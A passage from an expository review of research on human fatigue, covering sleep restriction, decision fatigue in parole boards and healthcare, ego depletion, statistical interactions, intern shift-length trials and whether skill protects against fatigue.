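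Van Dongen and colleagues found that lapses increased almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours a day. The table shows what this means for each group, assuming for simplicity that they slept whenever they were in bed.

| Time in bed | Awake each day | Excess each day | Excess after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 16 hours | 0.16 hours | 2 hours |
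| 6 hours | 18 hours | 2.16 hours | 30 hours |
| 4 hours | 20 hours | 4.16 hours | 58 hours |

Someone who has missed two nights of sleep and been awake for 60 hours has about 44 hours of excess wakefulness, which is between the totals for the 6-hour and 4-hour groups. The 15.84-hour figure is an average from small groups of young adults, so it is not a reliable limit for any particular person.

The participants hardly noticed that their performance was declining. Their sleepiness ratings rose at first, then changed little while performance continued to fall, and did not differ clearly between 4 and 6 hours in bed. Kayser and colleagues conclude that self-rated sleepiness is not a reliable guide to performance during sleep restriction. An operator in the second week of short nights may honestly report being no more tired than the week before, yet be performing worse.

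According to *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* (2025), the structure of participants' sleep in Van Dongen's experiment did not change cumulatively over the 14 nights, so it didn't show a growing debt either. This fits the equations, in which sleep pressure soon levels off, but sleep pressure alone then can't explain the growing number of lapses. Later models add a slower process that builds up over days or weeks.

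People don't make up lost sleep hour for hour. In *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* (2012), 36 young adults had 6 hours a night for sleep in one week and 10 in another, and stayed awake for about 40 hours after each week. They slept nearly 20 hours less in the week of 6-hour nights, but when they then had 12 hours in bed after the 40 hours awake, they slept only 20 minutes longer than after the week of 10-hour nights. The 12-hour limit and the 40 hours awake left little room for a larger difference. Even so, the length of one recovery sleep is a poor measure of how much sleep someone has lost.

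Kayser and colleagues report that one night of sleep can restore performance after total sleep deprivation, but that recovery from sleep restriction takes several nights. A single long sleep before Monday's shift may therefore not repair the effects of a week of short nights.

### Which abilities suffer most?

In 2010 Julian Lim and David Dinges combined the results of 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for less than 48 hours. Lapses in simple attention, as in the vigilance test, increased by 0.78 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average sleep-deprived person had more lapses than about 78% of rested people. Accuracy in reasoning fell by only 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The effects on working memory and more complex kinds of attention were between these two.

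Fatigue impairs performance on vigilance tests more than on reasoning tests, even though reasoning is harder than pressing a button. A reasoning test is usually more interesting, and a person who drifts off for a second can often pick up the problem again, whereas on a vigilance test any such lapse counts against them.

Fatigue can make complex work unsafe. Kayser and colleagues describe studies in which sleep loss did more harm to flexible thinking, such as coming up with new ideas about an unexpected problem, than to logical tasks with fixed rules. Sleep-deprived people also made more errors when switching between two tasks, and were worse at noticing and correcting their own mistakes. In Rasmussen's terms, a tired operator might apply a familiar rule correctly but have trouble noticing that it no longer fits. Many complex jobs also depend on simple attention. For example, a tired radiologist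 may still be able to reason about a shadow on a scan but miss it because their attention lapses while it is in view.

### Differences between people

Some people cope with sleep loss much better than others, and the differences are stable. *Trait Interindividual Differences in the Magnitude of Subjective Sleepiness from Sleep Inertia* (2021) describes an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in which participants stayed awake for 36 hours on three occasions, at least two weeks apart. They spent 6 hours a night in bed for the week before one session, and 12 hours a night for the week before each of the other two.

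In 2004, Van Dongen and colleagues reported results from 21 people tested after several separate nights without sleep. Stable differences between individuals accounted for 68% to 92% of the variation, depending on the measure. People who did badly after one sleepless night tended to do badly after the others, and performance when rested did not predict who would do badly.

The people who felt sleepiest were not necessarily those with the most lapses. An employer who relies on staff to judge their own fitness to work may therefore send home some who could have carried on and keep others who should have stopped.

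### Comparisons with alcohol

Safety campaigns often compare sleep loss with drinking. In 1997 Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid had 40 people do a hand-eye tracking task in two sessions. In one they stayed awake for 28 hours, and in the other they drank until their blood alcohol reached 0.10%. After 17 hours awake, they performed about as badly as they did at 0.05%, the drink-driving limit in many countries, and after 24 hours, about as badly as at 0.10%. In 2000 Ann Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer found similar results for 17 to 19 hours awake, but only on some of their tests.

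These equivalents show that an ordinary late night can measurably impair people, but they are not exact. They depend on the task, and a reasoning test would presumably give different figures from a tracking task. They also mix the effects of time awake and time of day. Someone who got up at seven has been awake for seventeen hours at midnight, when the body clock is already lowering alertness. Equal average scores may also hide different errors, since a sleepy person can respond normally for a while and then miss a signal completely. People also differ so much in how they cope with sleep loss that no number of hours awake corresponds to the same amount of alcohol for everyone.

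### Prolonged mental work

Mental work can also tire people who have slept well. Most experiments have participants do one task for an hour or more while their performance declines, so it is hard to separate fatigue from boredom with that task or from the vigilance decrement. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) also describes a better design, in which one group does a tiring task while another waits, and then both groups do a different task.

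Dimitri van der Linden and colleagues used this design with a card-sorting test whose rules change without warning. The tired participants took longer to give up the old rule. They were also slower to make their first move in a puzzle that requires planning. In another study, tired people explored an unfamiliar computer program less systematically. A tired reviewer might keep looking for the earlier type of fault after a different type has begun to appear.

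Fatigue can also make it harder to switch between tasks. In a two-hour experiment, 33 people became slower and less accurate, and switching impaired their performance more as time went on. Hinss and colleagues cite another study in which this impairment did not grow with fatigue, and people switched faster when they had more time to prepare.

Fatigue seems to affect deliberate attention more than automatic attention to conspicuous objects. After 35 minutes on an attention test, participants were worse at directing their attention but just as good at responding to things that stood out. A tired operator might therefore react to a flashing light but neglect to check the gauges.

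The type of error can also change as fatigue gets worse. Professional train drivers worked two eight-hour shifts in a simulator on different days. When they were moderately fatigued, they took more unnecessary actions, such as braking too much. When they were extremely fatigued, these errors disappeared, but they left out far more necessary actions. Eight hours of driving also means eight more hours awake, so mental work may not have been the only cause.

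### Decision fatigue and the parole judges

Decision fatigue is a proposed effect of making one decision after another, and researchers define it in slightly different ways. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the idea that making decisions is demanding and eventually makes later decisions worse. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort. The difference is important because a decision that takes less effort can still be the right one.

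The best-known evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on Israeli parole boards. Most of the requests were for parole, and the rest were for changes such as removing a tracking device. The judges heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and took two breaks for food. The share of requests they granted fell from about 65% at the start of each session to almost zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the break.

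Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions drain mental resources, and that tired judges fall back on the status quo, which means keeping the prisoner in prison. Rejections did seem easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average, against 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written verdicts were about half as long. Nearly half of the "rejections" were postponements. The number of cases a judge had already decided predicted the rulings better than elapsed time, but the two were closely related. The researchers did not measure the judges' fatigue, and couldn't tell whether food, rest or a better mood caused the recovery.

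Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected later that year that the order of cases wasn't random. After talking to people involved in the hearings, they reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole. They also said that judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for whether a prisoner had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, notes that they did not say in their reply whether the decline was still as large.

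Glöckner first questions the size of the effect. A fall in favourable rulings from 65% to 5% is equivalent to 1.96 standard deviations, more than twice what psychologists conventionally call a large effect. He then simulated a judge who decides every case perfectly but avoids starting a long one just before a break. Favourable rulings take longer, so the judge tends to leave those cases for the next session. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. If 36% of all cases deserve a favourable ruling, only about 13% of the cases that still fit deserve one.

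The simulated judge's share of favourable rulings fell much like the real one, without any fatigue. But the simulation assumes that the judge can estimate how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say that the real judges knew nothing about it in advance. Glöckner accepts that this is a strong assumption. When he removed it, the decline was much smaller, at about 15 percentage points. Part of that remaining decline arose because the original graph left out the last 5% of cases in each session. Long, favourable cases are more likely to use up the remaining time, so leaving out the last cases removes too many favourable rulings. Danziger and colleagues had reported in a supplement that the fall was about 45 points, not 65, when they plotted only the first 80% of cases.

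Two of the original researchers later returned to the same parole boards with new data. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) covers 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, including the cases at the end of sessions. The share of prisoners who received parole fell from about 60% to about 30%. This drop is roughly 0.7 standard deviations, which is large but much smaller than the original effect.

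Meier and colleagues also tested the earlier objections. The decline didn't depend on whether prisoners had lawyers, and they found little sign that judges were aiming for a particular session length. However, their account of the case order is hard to reconcile with the 2011 paper's. According to the 2011 paper, the order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's attorney arrived. Meier and colleagues report that, according to officials, the prison service set the order at random, though traffic could change it, and only about 40% of their prisoners had a lawyer. Some decline probably occurred in these hearings, but it is less clear that tired judges caused it. Other courts don't all show the same pattern. Meier and colleagues cite a study of asylum judges who were less likely to approve applicants seen earlier in the day.

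### Does self-control run out?

The idea that decisions drain a mental resource comes from the theory of ego depletion. It holds that every act of self-control uses up some of a limited supply, so people have less left for later tasks, even unrelated ones. Early laboratory studies seemed to support the theory, but many were small.

In 2016 Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues ran the same test of ego depletion in 23 laboratories with 2,142 people. They found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. Defenders of the theory argued that the first task had not been tiring enough. Kathleen Vohs, who had helped to develop the theory, then led a test in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people, using procedures chosen to suit the theory. Her team's study, published in 2021, found an effect of 0.06, again not significant. Another multi-laboratory study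 that year, by Junhua Dang and colleagues, did find an effect, but only of about 0.1.

If ego depletion exists, its effect in these experiments is far too small to explain a parole rate that halves within a few hours. Glöckner acknowledges that a long day in court might be more tiring than a short laboratory task. Andersson and colleagues offer another explanation for decision fatigue, in which mental effort becomes more burdensome as people tire. A tired person then gathers less information about each case and relies more on what similar cases are usually like. This theory doesn't depend on a mental resource running out, and it makes a testable prediction.

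### Doctors and nurses

Most research on decision fatigue at work concerns healthcare. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) covers 23 articles, 13 of them from that field. In 2014 Jeffrey Linder and colleagues reported that US doctors prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections more often as a clinic session went on. By the fourth hour, the odds of a prescription were 26% higher than in the first. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a prescription satisfies the patient, shortens the appointment and takes less thought. It also cites a study by Philpot and colleagues in which doctors prescribed more opioids for back pain by the end of the day.

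Surgeons, by contrast, seem to schedule fewer operations as a shift goes on. In an earlier study by Persson and colleagues, an orthopaedic clinic scheduled operations for about 40% of the patients seen first in a half-day shift and 20% of those seen last. Researchers have therefore attributed both more treatment and less treatment to decision fatigue. Andersson and colleagues complain that studies seldom make clear in advance which direction the theory predicts, but that almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.

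Patients may also differ over the day. People who come to a clinic late in the afternoon may be sicker, or may have waited until after work, so a doctor may be right to treat them differently.

Andersson and colleagues designed their 2025 study to avoid both problems. They used records from a Swedish telephone service on which nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care, on a five-level scale. A journal accepted their plan before they had access to the new data, so they couldn't choose their predictions or methods to suit the results. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings to be safe, and would more often choose their own most common rating for that type of call.

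The data covered 231,076 calls, but the main tests used only the fewer than 10,000 that allowed a fair comparison. The first test compared two groups of nurses answering calls in the early afternoon: morning-shift nurses who had been working for 6.5 hours on average, and colleagues who had been working for about half an hour. Calls went to whoever was free, so both groups had similar patients. The second test compared calls just before and just after a break, within long runs of calls with little rest between calls.

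Neither prediction came true. Nurses near the end of a shift rated calls 0.05 standard deviations more urgent than those who had just started, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.10. Before breaks, the differences went against the prediction but were also small enough to be chance. In all four tests, the data favoured no effect over the predicted effect by more than 22 to 1.

Those odds overstate the case against a small effect. The test compares "no effect" with a range of possible effects, and the researchers' range was wide enough to include shifts of ten points or more on a five-level scale. With a range that wide, the test will nearly always favour "no effect" when the observed effect is tiny. The interval is more informative. It includes a slight rise in urgency ratings but excludes an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which the researchers had chosen because it was half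 the size of the effect among the surgeons.

In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. The callers also change over the day, so this rise may not be due to decision fatigue. Many clinics close in the evening, for example, and people with minor complaints may wait until morning. A study that measured fatigue only by time of day could have used these figures to reach the opposite conclusion, so studies of that kind are weak evidence, however many patients they include.

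The Swedish result comes from one service, where software guides the nurses through each call and may make their ratings more consistent. The study also did not measure how tired the nurses felt. It is still the strongest test so far, and its result makes it unlikely that a day of making decisions has a large, general effect on judgement.

### Worse decisions or only different ones?

Even a real shift in decisions during the day doesn't show that the decisions get worse. Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients with sore throats in the morning and 100 in the afternoon, and 20 in each group need antibiotics. The doctor writes 40 prescriptions in the morning and 45 in the afternoon. The table gives two possible explanations.

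| | Patients who needed antibiotics and got them | Patients who got them unnecessarily | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 1.37 |
| Afternoon, readier to prescribe | 17 of 20 | 28 of 80 | 1.42 |
| Afternoon, worse at telling who needs them | 15 of 20 | 30 of 80 | 0.99 |

In the second row the doctor's criterion is more lenient, but sensitivity (d′) is almost unchanged. In the third row the doctor has become less able to tell the patients apart. The doctor writes 45 prescriptions in both cases, and most studies of decision fatigue have only that kind of total. The Swedish study has the same limitation, because nobody knows which urgency ratings were correct. It could have missed a loss of accuracy that left the average rating unchanged.

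Results are mixed in studies where researchers know the right answers. English mammogram readers recalled fewer women for further tests as a session went on, without clearly detecting fewer cancers. In a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, financial analysts became less accurate and relied more on shortcuts such as rounding as they issued more forecasts in a day. However, analysts may choose the order of their forecasts and could leave the difficult companies until last.

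The new parole data offer a rare way to judge the quality of legal decisions, because Meier and colleagues recorded who had returned to prison by 2013. They treated a case's place in the session as if it were random, and used it to estimate the effect of early release. By their estimate, each extra percentage point in a prisoner's chance of parole reduced the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points. If this is right, the late refusals were worse decisions, at least for preventing reoffending. But the figures would look much the same if prisoners with poorer prospects tended to come late in a session for reasons missing from the files, since they would get parole less often and return to prison more often. Meier and colleagues consider this unlikely because the characteristics they could check were similar throughout the session.

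The evidence that sleep loss makes people perform worse is much stronger than the evidence that making many decisions does. Researchers can randomly assign how long people sleep, and a missed signal on the vigilance test is an error whatever the person's preferences. A manager with a limited budget for reducing fatigue should therefore worry more about a reviewer who has had a week of short nights than about one who has made 25 decisions since breakfast.

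## Do attention, skill and fatigue change one another's effects?

A reviewer who slept badly may also be new to the job and behind on the queue. Each problem could add its own errors, or one could make another's effects worse. A manager would plan shifts differently depending on which is true. If fatigue does little harm to experienced staff, for example, they are the best people to work at night.

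One problem can also cause another. According to *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, too much work may lead to active fatigue, and monotonous work with too little to do may lead to passive fatigue. An unskilled operator who takes longer over each item could fall behind and tire sooner. That is different from fatigue harming unskilled operators more than skilled ones, which statisticians call an interaction. To measure an interaction separately, researchers need to compare people who are equally tired but differ in skill.

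### Adding up response times

In 1969 the psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed the additive-factors method, which tests whether two variables affect the same stage of a mental process. Suppose a person first recognises a signal and then chooses a response, and the total time is the sum of the times for the two stages. If blurring the signal slows only recognition, and an awkward rule about which button to press slows only the choice, the two delays should add up. If both variables affect the same stage, each will probably change the size of the other's effect.

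For example, suppose people take 400 milliseconds with a clear signal and an easy rule. Blurring the signal raises this to 460, and the awkward rule raises it to 500. If the delays add up, people should take 560 milliseconds with both. If they take 640, the interaction is:

640 − 460 − 500 + 400 = 80 milliseconds

The method assumes that one stage finishes before the next begins. In 1979 James McClelland showed that overlapping stages, each passing on partial results, can also produce nearly additive delays. Interactions are also hard to detect, so a small study may miss one that exists. With four equal groups, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of either variable's average effect, so measuring the interaction equally precisely takes four times as many people.

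In 1983 the psychologist Andries Sanders used Sternberg's method to connect stages of thinking with a person's state. *Stress and information processing* describes his model as combining Sternberg's logic with a theory of three brain systems: arousal, activation and effort. In the model, a person registers a signal, extracts its features, chooses a response and prepares the movement. Arousal supports extracting features. *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (Staal, 2004) quotes a definition of arousal as the level of nervous-system activity between sleep and alertness. Activation, or readiness to act, supports preparing the movement. Effort supports choosing a response, and can also correct arousal or activation that is too low or too high.

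If sleep loss lowers arousal, it should slow responses more when the signal is blurred than when it is clear, but by about the same amount whether the rule for responding is easy or awkward. Sanders and two colleagues reported roughly this pattern in 1982. By the same reasoning, whether fatigue interacts with skill should depend on which stage the skill improves. A radiologist's skill lies largely in picking out faint features, so on this model sleep loss and lack of skill could well worsen each other's effects.

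A similar model has helped to explain attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *A Review of Heterogeneity in Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* cites studies in which offering rewards or presenting signals faster brought the performance of people with ADHD up to normal levels. They were evidently able to do the task but were not in the right state for it.

Effort makes Sanders's model hard to test, because a person with low arousal who tries hard may respond as quickly as one with normal arousal who does not. *Steps to a formal analysis of the cognitive-energetic model of stress* (1986) argued that researchers need formal analysis and computer simulation to find out whether they can identify the effects of the separate processes.

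### The choice of scale

Suppose fatigue raises the error rate from 2% to 4% among experts and from 10% to 20% among novices. Does it harm novices more? The table gives four ways to measure the change. (The odds of an error are the number of errors divided by the number of correct answers, and the last row uses the function z from signal detection theory.)

| Effect of fatigue | Experts | Novices |
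|---|---|---|
| Extra errors per 1,000 items | 20 | 100 |
| Error rate multiplied by | 2 | 2 |
| Odds of an error multiplied by | 2.04 | 2.25 |
| Change in z | 0.30 | 0.44 |

If experts and novices start with very different error rates and both rates double, there is no interaction when we compare ratios, but there is a large one when we count extra errors. The choice of scale can also reverse which group appears more affected. If errors rise from 1% to 3% among experts and from 20% to 30% among novices, the experts have the larger proportional increase, but the novices have the larger increase in percentage points.

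Geoffrey Loftus pointed out in 1978 that if two groups swap ranks between conditions, no rescaling that keeps scores in the same order can remove the interaction. If experts made fewer errors than novices when rested but more when tired, for example, fatigue would harm experts more on any such scale. Researchers seldom find that skill and fatigue interact this way.

Milliseconds suit Sternberg's method because the durations of successive stages add up. Error rates have no natural scale, so the right scale depends on the question. A manager staffing a day shift and a night shift should count errors. In the first example, if each shift handles 1,000 items, assigning experts to nights and novices to days gives 140 errors in total, and the opposite arrangement gives 220. An engineer who multiplies every operator's error rate by the same factor for fatigue is assuming that the ratio of tired to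 rested error rates is the same for everyone, which could be wrong.

### Protecting the main task

The psychologist Robert Hockey argued in 1997 that people under strain usually protect their main task by trying harder, and that this extra effort has side effects. They may neglect secondary tasks, or switch to a simpler way of working that relies less on memory. They may also find the work more stressful and avoid anything demanding afterwards. Alternatively, they can lower their standards for the main task, which takes less effort.

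In a 1998 experiment by Hockey and two colleagues, people managed a simulated spacecraft life-support system after a night without sleep. They controlled it about as well as when rested but did worse on side tasks. A tired reviewer might likewise reach the usual verdict on each file but stop writing notes or noticing that several files have the same fault, so a manager who checked only the verdicts would see no effect of fatigue.

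This account helps explain why fatigue seems harmless in some studies. *Cognitive workload across subjective and electrodermal measures in relation to previous-night sleep* suggests that people can sometimes stay as accurate after poor sleep by drawing more on the brain's control networks, though the task is likely to feel harder. In *Effects of overnight military training and acute battle stress*, soldiers who had been up all night did poorly on monotonous tasks but showed no impairment when deciding whether to shoot, a shorter and more engaging task with immediate feedback.

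Effort can't always make up for fatigue, however. *Theoretical organization of results* describes three studies of response times in which both rewards and caffeine improved performance. As the task went on, people's fastest responses stayed about as fast, but some responses became much slower. Caffeine prevented this slowing, but rewards did not. This fits Sanders's distinction between effort and arousal, and suggests that a bonus would not keep a tired operator alert through a long shift.

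If Hockey is right, fatigue and workload should worsen each other's effects. A tired operator who is already using extra effort to keep up has less effort to spare when more work arrives. Hospitals tested something close to this, partly by accident, when they shortened doctors' shifts.

### Shorter shifts in one hospital

American hospitals have traditionally had newly qualified doctors, called interns, work shifts of 24 hours or more. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) tested a shorter schedule in two intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. On the traditional schedule, interns worked up to 34 hours in a row and about 80 hours a week. The new schedule limited them to about 16 hours in a row and 60 to 63 a week. Each intern worked one schedule in one unit and the other schedule in the other,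 in a randomly assigned arrangement.

The hospital used four interns for the shorter schedule instead of three. Three interns working 80 hours a week provide 240 hours, and four working 60 to 63 hours provide 240 to 252, so each intern worked fewer hours without having to look after more patients at once.

Doctors followed the interns day and night, for 5,888 hours in total, and recorded suspected errors. Two other doctors, who did not know which schedule the intern was on, then classified each incident. An error counted as serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so. For example, one intern ordered ten times the right dose of a drug, and a nurse caught the mistake.

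Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the shorter one. They made 24 serious diagnostic errors on the traditional schedule and 3 on the shorter one, although the traditional schedule covered more patient-days. The rate of serious errors that did not involve interns hardly changed, so the interns had not passed their errors on to colleagues. Preventable injuries caused by interns also fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

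The interns slept nearly an hour more a day on the shorter schedule. Barger, Ayas and colleagues (2006) note in *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* that the interns' attention failed about twice as often on the traditional schedule, according to recordings of their brain activity. Fatigue is therefore a plausible cause of the extra errors. But the trial covered only one hospital, and the observers who first recorded the errors knew which schedule the interns were on. Landrigan and colleagues also warned that other hospitals might not get the same benefit. If doctors work fewer hours, either each doctor has more patients at a time or patients change doctors more often, and both can cause errors.

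### Shorter shifts in six hospitals

That warning proved important in a larger trial, ROSTERS, which many of the same researchers reported in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020). The trial studied residents in at least their second year of training in six children's intensive care units across the United States. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with a 16-hour limit, in random order, with four months to settle in before each period. Each hospital decided how to staff the shorter shifts.

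On the shorter shifts, residents worked 61.9 hours a week instead of 68.4 and slept 52.9 hours instead of 49.1. They slept less than four hours on 9% of days instead of 25%, and did better on tests of alertness. Yet their rate of serious errors rose 23%, from 79.0 to 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days. After the planned adjustment for hospital and period, the relative risk was 1.53 (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.72).

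Residents also had more patients, an average of 8.8 each instead of 6.7. Serious errors rose in the three units with the most patients per resident at the start, did not clearly change in two, and fell by about three-quarters in the unit with the fewest.

Workload is the most obvious explanation, but the shorter shifts also meant that more patients changed doctors each evening. Landrigan and colleagues thought these handovers were an unlikely explanation because they increased in all six units, while errors rose in only three. Units with better handovers could still have coped better, though the researchers saw no obvious sign of this.

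If we subtract the residents' errors from the units' total, the remaining errors also rose, from 52.5 to 84.2 per 1,000 patient-days. Overloaded residents may have caught fewer of their colleagues' mistakes. The data collectors also knew, as in Boston, which schedule was in force, and may have recorded more errors under one than the other. The researchers thought differences in data collection were unlikely to explain their main results.

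### What adjusting for workload can establish

After the trial, the researchers estimated what effect the shorter shifts would have had if workload had stayed the same. They tried three ways of including the number of patients per resident in the statistical model.

| How the model included workload | Relative risk of a serious error on shorter shifts |
|---|---|
| Not included (main result) | 1.53 |
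| As a continuous number | 0.54 |
| In four groups | 0.74 |
| In three groups | 1.32 |

Depending on the method, shorter shifts either nearly halved errors or raised them by a third. Landrigan and colleagues said this suggested the model was unstable, and called the workload findings exploratory. In their summary, they reported only that, after adjustment for workload, the shorter shifts were "no longer associated with an increase in errors".

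Brigham and Women's Hospital presented the result much more confidently in its press release, *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*. In it, the senior author, Charles Czeisler, says that after adjustment the new schedule was "associated with a 50 percent reduction in medical errors". That matches the most favourable of the three estimates, and the release omits the other two. It also states that total working hours were the same on both schedules, although the paper reports a difference of 6.5 hours a week.

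An adjustment like this is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. The researchers randomised the order of the schedules, so differences between the two periods should be due to the schedules, their consequences or chance. But they did not randomise the number of patients per resident, which depended on each hospital's budget and habits. Those could also affect errors in other ways. For example, a hospital that is short of residents may also be short of experienced supervisors, and the model's estimate of the effect of workload could then include errors caused by poor supervision.

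The trial also had little data on workload, because the researchers calculated only one average for each unit on each schedule, which gives 12 figures for thousands of patients. Because workload rose with the change of schedule, the data included few cases of residents on different schedules with similar numbers of patients. The estimated effect of the schedule therefore depends heavily on assumptions about how errors increase with workload.

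A further difficulty is that the new schedule partly caused the rise in workload. The main result, 1.53, measures what happened when these hospitals shortened shifts as they did. Adjusting for workload instead estimates the effect of shorter shifts with enough extra staff to keep workload from rising, which these hospitals did not try.

The two trials together cover three of the four combinations that Sternberg's method would need. The table gives the residents' or interns' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days.

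| | Usual number of patients | More patients |
|---|---|---|
| Long shifts | 136.0 (Boston), 79.0 (six hospitals) | Not tested |
| Short shifts | 100.1 (Boston) | 97.1 (six hospitals) |

We can compare figures only within a trial, because the doctors, patients and hospitals differed between trials. Because of the missing combination, nobody knows whether extra patients harm doctors on long shifts more than rested ones. A trial that randomized both shift length and the number of doctors could answer this, but it would need funding for the additional doctors.

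Two other large trials of shorter shifts, FIRST in surgery and iCOMPARE in internal medicine, found no change in deaths. Neither specified how hospitals should reorganise their staff, so the benefits of more sleep and the harms of a heavier workload could have cancelled out. This is only a possibility, because FIRST did not collect data on residents' workload.

Asking doctors what caused their errors does not solve the problem. Barger and colleagues surveyed 2,737 interns every month for a year. Interns reported a serious error they blamed on fatigue in 3.8% of months with no long shifts and 16% of months with five or more. Errors they blamed on something else increased much less. But an intern who has just worked 30 hours has an obvious reason to blame fatigue, even for an error that came from having too many patients. Interns also worked about 79 hours a week in months with five or more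 long shifts, compared with 56 in months with none.

The Boston trial remains good evidence that shorter shifts can reduce errors when the hospital adds enough staff. ROSTERS shows that better-rested doctors don't necessarily make fewer errors. Heavier workload is probably part of the reason, but the trial doesn't establish how large a part.

### Does skill protect against fatigue?

There is good reason to expect skilled people to cope better when tired. On Norman and Bobrow's curve, performance stops improving beyond a certain amount of effort, and practice usually lowers that amount. Fatigue may therefore reduce an expert's capacity without worsening their performance, while a novice who needed their full capacity makes more errors. The expert would lose this advantage on a task hard enough to require their full capacity too.

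Studies of radiologists partly support this. In one study that Waite and colleagues describe, residents found fewer lumps in CT scans after a day of reading, but the accuracy of senior radiologists did not change. In another, residents with less than two years' experience performed worse after more hours at work.

After an overnight shift, both residents and senior radiologists were less accurate at finding broken bones in X-rays and took longer to look at the fractures. Viewing times increased more among residents. The tired senior radiologists moved their eyes in much the same way as rested residents, so fatigue had temporarily removed part of the advantage that experience gave them.

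*Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (Radiological Society of North America, 2022) reports on a larger study of more than 40,000 breast-screening examinations at 12 offices in Rhode Island. The examinations used tomosynthesis, which produces hundreds of images per examination instead of the usual four. Among radiologists with five years' experience or less, the odds of recalling a woman for further tests rose by 11.5% with every hour of the day. The study found no evidence of a rise among more experienced radiologists.

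An 11.5% increase per hour would multiply the odds of recall by about 2.4 over eight hours. A radiologist who recalled 9% of women at the start of the day would recall 19% by the end. But the study measured the time of day, not fatigue, and women screened late in the day may differ from those screened early. A higher recall rate could also mean that radiologists were more cautious about missing cancer but no worse at recognising it. The English mammogram readers, by contrast, recalled fewer women as a session continued, though that study measured the time since a break.

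A clear effect in one group and no clear effect in the other doesn't prove that the two groups differ, because the second estimate may be less precise. Researchers have to test the difference directly. The study's co-author Ana Lourenco called for follow-up work with more radiologists and more specific levels of experience.

For people in other demanding jobs, the evidence comes mostly from small studies. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers* (Smithies, Toth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 14 studies of 246 people, including soldiers, doctors, athletes and oil-refinery operators. All were limited to about two to six hours of sleep or time in bed a night for one to seven nights. They often did worse on simple tests of vigilance, much like everyone else. Most studies found no decline on complex tasks with fixed rules, such as surgical exercises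 or shooting at targets.

In one study, soldiers had to shoot at enemies and spare friends, using colour to tell them apart. Short nights did not increase their errors when the colours kept the same meaning, but when the meanings changed frequently, the soldiers made more errors after just one night with two hours in bed.

These results don't establish that expertise protected people on the complex tasks. None of the studies compared experts with novices, and some of the "elite" participants were trainees. Some participants also had unusual reasons to try hard. One group of infantrymen could earn a long weekend off, and the best performers in a study that found no decline in vigilance among medical residents won 100 Canadian dollars. Surgeons in another study did better on simulated operations after a 24-hour shift than before it, but they may have improved through practice, since they all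 took the tests in the same order.

Selection could also make experts look resistant to fatigue. If people who cope badly with sleep loss tend to leave jobs with night work, the experienced people who remain will cope unusually well, even if experience itself gives no protection. In that case, experienced day staff who moved to nights would generally not cope as well.

### A basketball experiment

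*Effects of mental fatigue on basketball decision-making and visual search behavior* (Li, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) compared 20 highly skilled basketball players, 20 intermediate players and 20 novices, all male students. Half of each group, chosen at random, first did 600 trials of a tiring task, naming the ink colour of words that spelled out colours. The other half rested. Everyone then watched 30 clips of professional games and decided whether the player should pass, drive towards the basket or shoot.

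Fatigue slowed novices by 450 milliseconds but did not significantly slow intermediate or highly skilled players. The interaction between skill and fatigue was statistically significant for response time but not for accuracy, which averaged 98% among highly skilled players, 87% among intermediate players and 73% among novices.

Skill seems to have protected the players' response times, though novices were slower to begin with, so the same percentage delay would add more milliseconds to their responses. We can learn little from the accuracy results. The average highly skilled player made less than one error in 30 clips, so even a doubling of errors would be hard to detect with ten players in each condition. The players also had no strict time limit and could take longer to avoid mistakes, whereas in a real game a half-second hesitation may leave a player with no one to pass to.

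Li and colleagues used a sleepiness scale to confirm that the task had tired people, though they acknowledge that sleepiness is not the same as mental fatigue. Their result also comes from one kind of tiring task followed by a test on a screen. Together with the studies of radiologists, it makes it likely that skill gives some protection against fatigue in work a person has practised. The evidence is much too limited to estimate how many hours of lost sleep a given amount of experience can offset.

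### Judging the same case twice

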